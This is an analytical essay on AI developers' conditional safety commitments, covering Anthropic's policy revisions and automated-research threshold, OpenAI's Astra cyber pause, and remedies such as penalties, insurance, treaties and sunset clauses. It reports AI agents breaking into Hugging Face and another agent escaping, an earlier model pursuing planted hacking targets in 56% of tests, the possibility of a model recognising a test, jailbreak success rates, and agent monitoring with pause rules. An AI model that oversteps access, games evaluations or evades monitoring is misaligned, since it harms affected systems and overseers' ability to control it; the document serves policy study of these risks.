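Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments moved slowly, and an uncertain result was a weak argument for moving faster. Some of the stronger safeguards were also more than any single company could put in place alone. The research institute RAND had described a security level that would stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and called it "currently not possible".

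These reasons rest on a collective action problem. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) makes the same argument and admits that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore removed its commitment to pause before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

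Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until it can too. Companies rarely know that much about their rivals. In the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless, Anthropic doesn't promise a delay but says it would "strongly consider" one.

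Williams and Freund began with a negative view of version 3.0 and ended with a more positive one. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused anyway, and that under the old policy it could have used the exception and claimed that its own models added little to the total risk. They thought it was better to be open about this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also valued the addition of regular risk reports that cover models used only inside the company and a published roadmap of safety goals. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra openness, and that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

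The more a threshold requires of a company, the more reason the company has to misjudge its own model, as Anthropic also argues. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had met a threshold could oblige the company to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop work.

Anthropic's judgement about automated research that February shows how much room there was for such a bias. Under version 2.2, a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had made the risks acceptable. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examines how Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do that job. METR found that the model had already reached the top of most relevant tests, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. They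 may have been right, but they worked for the company that would have had to provide the explanation if they had judged the model capable. Version 3.0 dropped the entry-level threshold the same month and kept a higher one.

Supporters and critics of the new policy disagreed about what the old one had promised. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made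 no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The footnote supports Karnofsky's account of what the policy formally allowed. But the company's own summary encouraged people to read the policy as binding, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never corrected it.

### August 2026: OpenAI and Astra

On the night of 6 August, two and a half weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, its evaluators concluded that they could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only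 a general goal.

*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

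Eleven days later OpenAI gave details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning (training through trial, error and reward) on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was a significant share of other work on Astra. The new monitoring system used roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it watched. If it flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

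On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to gain full control of the machine. OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient for release, but at first only a small group of testers would get the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August.

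OpenAI appears to have done what the framework in force at the time required. It announced the possible problem within a day instead of spending weeks trying to be certain, and it strengthened the safeguards before release.

But the if-then commitment explains only part of the slowdown. OpenAI says that the two-week training pause came in the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, and that it had stopped some work immediately after the break-in, before anyone had rated Astra. An embarrassed company under political pressure might have done much of this without a framework. The Critical rating added stricter rules for Astra itself, which OpenAI might not have imposed on a model that had not been involved in the incident.

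OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, 25 days after the first warning. When tested with attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor 59%. About one attempt in twelve got past Astra, leaving other layers of protection to stop it. OpenAI built another test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and planted tempting targets around them. The earlier model went after the targets in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, provided Astra did not recognise the test.

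OpenAI warned that these safeguards would sometimes block users' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports.

### November 2026: a threshold met in advance

Anthropic's remaining threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic considers the second condition met when it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

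"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. Suppose that developers normally triple both their computing and their training efficiency each year. That is a ninefold improvement in one year and an 81-fold improvement in two. A company whose computing still only triples would have to make training 27 times as efficient to achieve the 81-fold improvement in one year, which is three years of efficiency gains.

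In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if new research ideas depend equally on researchers' work and on computing for experiments, tripling the pace of ideas without more computing requires nine times as much work, because the square root of nine is three. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times as much work at the start, and perhaps ten by now, because easy ideas run out faster. Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold gain. The model is very simple, but it suggests that a company's research may already have changed a great deal by the time overall progress doubles.

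#### Almost two

In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR received a private version of the report and could compare it with the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor".

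METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that gives a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Probably nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

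In a second review, covering the following months, METR staff analysed internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review and did not see the redacted material, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). The company's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

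*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and on 2 November it added that this had happened before. By then it also expected that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold.

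Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because an acceleration shows up in benchmarks only after the research behind it has finished, and by then the company may already be using the faster models to build the next ones. But relying on a forecast also makes the decision harder to check, because Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

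The policy then requires Anthropic to do ambitious security research, keep central records of all important AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic must also test its models' alignment, which is how reliably they behave as intended, and publish the results with an outside review. None of these duties involves a pause. It is unclear whether all the duties have begun, because the two promises to delay development apply to a model that crosses the threshold, while the November decision was about the company's pace.

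#### The six-week delay

On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay anyway, in an essay that also called for legislation. Reports differ on what was delayed. Nolan (2026) writes that the company pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, although the article is titled *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

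The danger this threshold covers comes from models working inside the company on their successors. Starting a model's training later slows that work, but holding the model back from customers doesn't. Amodei also wants a more direct measure, a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

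According to Nolan, Anthropic would use the delay to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and might extend it in January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Amodei called the decision proactive, not a reaction to any incident. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

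So Anthropic did more than its policy required, nine months after dropping the promise that would have required it. The rise in the share price also weakens the assumption that slowing down always hurts a company financially, although six weeks is short and one morning's trading may reflect other news.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Amodei also asks for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The essay partly addresses Williams and Freund's complaint from the spring that a company blaming collective action problems should campaign harder for regulation.

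### Kept or rewritten?

Some evidence suggests that the commitments worked. Anthropic built its classifiers largely because its policy required them, and some other developers have introduced similar ones. By early 2026 eleven other companies had frameworks of this kind, and California, New York and the EU had built such frameworks into their rules. Two leading developers slowed their own work in 2026. Even the softer goals have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months before its target date. The company had compared the system with the results of its public reward programme, and judged that comparison itself.

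Someone who thinks the commitments failed can point to the timing of Anthropic's changes. Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before it had to comply, dropped the entry-level research threshold in the month when it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had reached it, and removed the pause before having to use it. It revised its remaining research threshold again on 8 July, a week before the date when METR thinks the company may already have crossed it. Under the revised wording, steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if AI makes it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic argues that such a trend would not lead to the runaway acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect.

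Some of the revisions placed stricter requirements on the company. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to demand outside reviews of risk reports. In July it began requiring itself to disclose every redaction in those reports.

One way to test the critics' reading is with a retroactive if-then commitment, which means judging what a company did after AI gained an ability against what it had promised, or would have promised, beforehand.

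| Trigger | Earlier promise | Promise in force at the time | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards, with security against most insiders | ASL-3 safeguards, without security against sophisticated insiders | Added the safeguards before it had proof |
| OpenAI, hacking, August 2026 | No further development unless safeguards bring the rating down to high, and no release above medium | Stronger safeguards during development and before release | Paused some work, then prepared a release with limited access |
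| Anthropic, research, November 2026 | Security against theft by hostile states, or a pause | Security research, records, alignment tests and outside review | Delayed its next model by at least six weeks |

By this standard, Anthropic came close to keeping its commitment in 2025, but its delay in 2026 fell well short of the older promise. OpenAI's case is harder to judge because its 2023 ratings accounted for safeguards, while its September statement uses a different test, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If Astra would still have rated high after safeguards, the 2023 rules would have barred its release.

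Judging companies by their early promises is attractive because they make those promises before revenue from a particular product depends on them. But they also know less at that point. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's early ability to copy itself and operate independently as a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards, and a year later it concluded that such models didn't need them. Holding the company strictly to the original trigger would have enforced that mistake. It would also have ignored the exceptions for cases where rivals were careless, which were part of Anthropic's promise from the start.

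Both readings are partly right, but about different parts of the commitment. Companies acted on the triggers and built the safeguards when the burden was moderate. Karnofsky's scheme relied on the promise to stop altogether to make the rest credible, but that promise has never really been tested, because Anthropic withdrew it and OpenAI decided within a month that its safeguards were sufficient. The delays of 2026 are evidence that companies are willing to slow down for a few weeks after a frightening summer, but they are poor evidence of what a company would do if the safeguards took two years to build.

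Anthropic stated most clearly that it had met its threshold in a prospectus, where a company can be sued for misleading investors. Its August report to the public, which carried no comparable risk, had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The company may have gained better evidence between the two documents. In February, it had also made it less burdensome to admit meeting the threshold, which weakened the incentive that Williams and Freund describe. Legal liability probably also encouraged the clearer statement.

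Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4, from July, as the current policy (Anthropic, 2026). The six-week delay and the 14-day waiting period therefore depend on Amodei's announcement, and Anthropic could end either without revising its policy.

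## How can a promise to act later be made to hold?

A company can make a promise sincerely and later find that keeping it is against its interest. Economists call this time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once the houses exist, letting them flood is worse than paying for a dam. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dam.

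An AI company that promises to pause is in a similar position. The promise immediately helps it hire people who worry about safety and gives lawmakers a reason to hold off. Later, a pause would leave staff idle and send customers to a rival, and by then the company has already had most of the benefit. Breaking the promise can still damage its reputation, but only if people notice, care and can penalise the company. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge before the pledge came due fits this pattern, although an honest change of mind would look the same from outside.

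### Why competition makes it worse

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that has crossed a danger threshold. If both pause, they have time to fix the problem. If only one pauses, it loses customers, and the danger remains because the other is still training. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
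| A continues | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by pausing and 3 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by continuing. B faces the same choice, so each company pauses only if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies can get stuck continuing, with 2 each, even though both would prefer to pause and get 4 each.

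If p is the chance that B pauses, pausing is worth 4p to A, and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. A therefore pauses only if p is above two-thirds. With more rivals, A needs to be surer of each one. If A has four rivals, and any one of them could spoil the pause by continuing, each must be slightly more than 90% likely to pause, since 0.9⁴ is just under two-thirds.

If racing ahead alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the leader can capture the whole market, each company does better by continuing whether or not the other pauses. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance no longer helps, because even a company certain that its rival will pause gains by continuing.

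People who disagree about voluntary commitments often disagree about which of these games the companies are playing. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That doesn't settle which game they are playing, because a company would refuse to pause alone in either.

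### Penalties and automatic rules

A fine for continuing can solve the prisoner's dilemma. With a fine above 1, each company prefers to pause when the other does, which turns the dilemma back into an assurance game. With a fine above 2, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. These thresholds apply if regulators catch every offender. If they catch half, the fine has to be twice as large.

Existing fines may be too small to make a company keep a promise to pause. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but it caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. These duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, so one fine is at most 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue. A company that would lose billions by pausing could pay the fine instead. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since they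 are liable only for breaking what they wrote. Penalties work better when legislators also write the commitments that companies must keep.

Lawmakers can also set a rule in advance so that nobody has to decide later whether to act. In Kydland and Prescott's example, a law against building on the flood plain would have meant that the government never had to refuse the dam. A compulsory waiting period after training works the same way for AI, because it applies whether or not anyone thinks the model is dangerous. But someone still has to decide which models the rule covers, and a company under pressure can argue that its new model is only a modest improvement. Lawmakers can later change the rule too, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk uses.

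In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of promises between states, Patell and Guest (2026) describe a stronger remedy they call a foreclosure guarantee, which makes breaking the promise difficult or impossible instead of only less attractive. A company might approximate this by giving an outside body one of the two digital keys needed to start a large training run, but it would then depend on that body to act quickly and keep the key safe.

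### Watching the rivals

A company in an assurance game can promise to pause if its rivals do. It loses little if they refuse, so this promise is easier to keep than an unconditional pledge. Anthropic's current policy contains such a promise, which applies only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor. But all the companies can make this promise in good faith and then each wait for the others to pause first.

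Companies can make a promise to act later hold by agreeing the terms together and letting outsiders check them. In September 2026, a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on frontier developers to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The statement's supporters wanted the framework in addition to laws because they expected AI to move faster than legislatures.

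*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes verification by embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, like the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with such evaluators.

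Evaluators can probably verify a pause more easily than they can verify that a model is safe, because a large training run occupies many chips and staff for weeks. But they need permission to tell outsiders what they find, and Anthropic's redactions this year kept readers from checking METR's conclusions. If only Anthropic lets evaluators in, they can reassure its rivals but can't tell Anthropic what those rivals are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma, good information can also confirm that someone has broken the agreement, but it doesn't deter them without a penalty.

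### Required insurance

Fines and lawsuits have little effect on a company that can't pay them. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, and could remove the risk for $300 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. But the company can't lose more than it owns. Its own expected loss is only $100 million, so it doesn't buy the precaution. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If the law required it to carry $40 billion of insurance, an insurer would have to charge at least $400 million to cover the risk, and the company would save money by removing the risk.

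*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers use to make clients more careful. They can charge risky clients more, make clients bear part of the loss, monitor them, refuse to cover them, or refuse to pay when they break the policy's terms. An insurer could use the same tools to enforce a promise to pause training at a set threshold by making the pause a condition of cover. If the law also banned uninsured training, a company that carried on past the threshold would lose its cover and therefore its right to operate.

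This depends on whether the insurer can see what the company does. If it can't, it charges careful and careless companies the same, and being insured gives a company less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Critics also point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or helped clients tick boxes and hide information.

Trout thinks insurance could help most with rare catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers, because ordinary market pressure does little to prevent them. He recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. He would encourage a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own, and would ban companies from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Developers in a mutual would pay for one another's accidents, which would give them a reason to watch one another. Trout works for the Artificial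 Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the idea but did not fund the research.

Even a well-designed mandate works only up to the limit of the insurance cover. In the example, $60 billion of the damage stays uninsured, and the worst AI disasters that people fear would be much larger.

### A treaty that waits for the danger

National laws can't stop a developer in another country. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (Otto, 2024) outlines an international if-then commitment on behalf of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to loss of control. Government AI safety institutes would set that threshold. Developers could continue if they showed a regulator that the risk was low enough, for example below 0.002% a year, which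 Otto gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors.

As with companies' if-then commitments, those who doubt the danger could still sign. Otto also thinks that once the strongest countries had signed, they would want to verify one another's compliance and prevent others from building uncontrollable AI.

One reader objected that the proposal left its most important detail, the danger level, for the institutes to work out. Otto accepted that this was unfinished, and it may be very hard to finish. If experience were the only evidence, a regulator would need about 150,000 model-years without a loss of control to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 0.002%. Reactor engineers can instead estimate risk by combining the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI system. The institutes would therefore have to use judgement, and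 they answer to governments that can change their priorities. Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

Time inconsistency is worse between states. Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe a "power shift" problem, in which penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a country that has pulled far ahead. Leaders and their intentions also change, and voters may not punish a government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. These problems apply to a conditional treaty, because it would take effect just when the leading country had most to gain by leaving it. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if rivals are unsure whether AI will bring such dominance, because they would then be less afraid and need less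 reassurance.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be sensible for governments to start with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Governments can also pursue both at once. Amodei welcomed the steps the White House took in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would give both governments some practice in sharing information before either has to rely on it.

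### What the autumn 2026 proposals would enforce

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack other systems.
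- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that staff fix the problems.

The accord has no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

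Outside auditors could make the companies more confident in one another, but under the accord the auditors report to the board of the company they audit, and rivals may never see their findings. The accord also sets no level of danger at which a company has to stop, so a company could comply and keep training a model that frightened its auditors. Much therefore depends on executives listening to warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from their staff well before the first break-ins (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

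#### Amodei's speed limit

Two months later Amodei proposed five principles for a law that would supply most of what the accord lacks (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Developers would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and another rule would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

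The government could block a release or an internal training run if the risk was unacceptable. Blocking a training run would penalise a company far more than a $1 million fine, and it would prevent the harm instead of punishing it afterwards. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. He wants a law because, as in the assurance game, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

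If a company finished a new frontier model every 120 days, Anthropic's own 14-day delay would keep the newest model out of capabilities research for about 12% of the time, while the proposed legal delay of 60 to 90 days would do so for 50% to 75%. Amodei defends the shorter delay in a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, arguing that even a limited delay prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during those 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Besides the delay, these steps include a pause in general releases until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve.

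The strongest practical objection is that legal waits could let Chinese developers catch up. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If each wait delayed a company's whole schedule by its full length, and Chinese developers didn't slow down, the lead would disappear after two to six models. The real effect would be smaller, because other research would continue during the wait. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centres and tightening security around model weights. The law would then depend on those measures working.

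*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports several of the proposals, including Amodei's view that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. But Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. If he is right, a law that made every company behave like Anthropic would enforce a promise that is too weak.

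#### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI executives Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more able than people) may become relative to humans. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

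The two companies want to restrict different things. A speed limit mostly needs a schedule and a rule about which models count, while a limit on capability needs a common measure. OpenAI proposes perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower score means better prediction.

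Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and outsiders could calculate it for every company's models, but they would need to use the same text for all of them, and no model could have seen that text in training. Like compute thresholds, a perplexity limit can miss improvements made after a model has learned to predict text. Further training or longer reasoning can make the model much better at hacking or research without necessarily improving its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a dangerous model.

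Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an earlier OpenAI framework on similar grounds in June. That framework was much more specific about preemption, which stops states from making their own rules, than about thresholds, measurement and assessors. OpenAI's willingness to slow down still has some value. Constantin reports that when another agent escaped in September, OpenAI halted work on its strongest models, which the company says made it lose ground to its rivals.

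### Can rivals legally agree to slow down?

On 18 September, people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's company and Google in a federal court in California. Huamani reports that they accuse the companies of making an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't oppose companies asking the government for regulation.

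American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, but similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement. Public support for an essay looks like weak evidence of an agreement. An actual agreement to slow down would be much harder to defend. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, holding that a court can't excuse a restraint of trade on the ground that competition itself is harmful. Rivals could solve an assurance game by agreeing that each will pause if the others do, but this is therefore the riskiest kind of promise under antitrust law.

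Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, because companies can probably share testing methods and accident reports without much legal risk, while agreeing on how fast each will improve its models would probably be riskier. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators.

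Guidance lets companies know what the government will challenge, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing, and private plaintiffs brought this case. A formal exemption would protect companies from those suits, but it would also let the largest ones discuss how hard to compete. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. An agreement that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. A law that sets the same waiting period for every company avoids most of the problem, because companies don't need an antitrust exemption to obey a statute. The Accord on Super Intelligence gives its signatories no antitrust protection, although they agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

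### Binding everyone to the wrong rule

A more binding promise does more harm if it turns out to be mistaken. Anthropic's early trigger for models that could copy themselves would have required safeguards that the company later judged unnecessary. A Lawfare commentary warns that many state and federal proposals treat AI as a static, uniform technology, so their definitions may not fit later models. Amodei (2026) concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was difficult to design the right policies before AI's more radical effects had appeared. He writes that Anthropic and other safety advocates therefore concentrated on measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws.

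One option is to bind companies to a procedure whose content can change. Sam Liccardo, a California congressman, wants CAISI to identify the industry's best safety practices and raise the standard as they improve. Companies that met the standard for a category of risk would be protected from liability under state law for that risk. They would lose the protection if they fell behind, which would give them a continuing reason to comply. However, the industry's best practices might still be inadequate if its practices were poor overall. The protection would also remove a penalty that Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep.

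Kydland and Prescott suggested instead making rules slow to change except in emergencies, with Congress setting economic policy rules that took effect only after two years. Two years is too long for AI, but a shorter delay could apply only to changes that weaken a commitment. A company could tighten its safeguards at once but would have to give, say, 90 days' notice before relaxing them, and could not relax them while a model was over the threshold. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to meet it. A company that had set a mistaken trigger would have to keep it for at least 90 days, and longer if its model had already crossed the threshold, so an outside body would need the power to grant exceptions.

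## Do sunset clauses lead to real review?

A rule that binds everyone can keep doing harm long after people realise it is mistaken. Sunset clauses are the usual remedy. Their supporters hope an expiry date will make legislators examine what a rule has done before they vote to extend it.

### The theory and its critics

Legislatures can repeal an ordinary law whenever they like, but an expiry date could still matter. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should lapse after 19 years, his estimate of the length of a generation. He thought the power of repeal was not an adequate substitute, because factions, bribes and unequal representation could keep a law in force against the people's wishes.

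Someone who wants to repeal a US law has to win over both chambers of Congress and usually the president. If the law has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it have to win them over instead.

Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that lawmakers should generally prefer temporary statutes when they respond to newly recognised risks. Temporary statutes let them act on weak evidence and decide again when they know more. Doubters can support the law because they will get another vote, and an agency that wants to keep its powers has to explain to the legislature how it used them. However, the legislature has to do the work of passing the law more than once.

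An expiry date doesn't produce evidence by itself, so the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás pays special attention to experimental legislation in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). An experimental rule applies to some people or places for a limited time, and officials evaluate the results before deciding whether to extend it. If a country required outside testing from half of its AI developers for three years, for instance, the other half would serve as a comparison group, which an ordinary sunset clause doesn't provide.

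In *Lasting legislation*, Kysar (2011) doubts that expiry dates usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and thinks they harm the political process. Congress may renew a rule without reviewing it, or let one lapse even though most members want it. Each deadline also gives lobbyists and individual members a chance to demand something in return for an extension.

### Surveillance powers

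Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened government surveillance powers. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005.

In 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act provisions that were due to expire. The renewal law also required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. The audit reported in 2007 that the FBI had misused them. The sunset clause had led to a real review, but the findings came a year after Congress voted.

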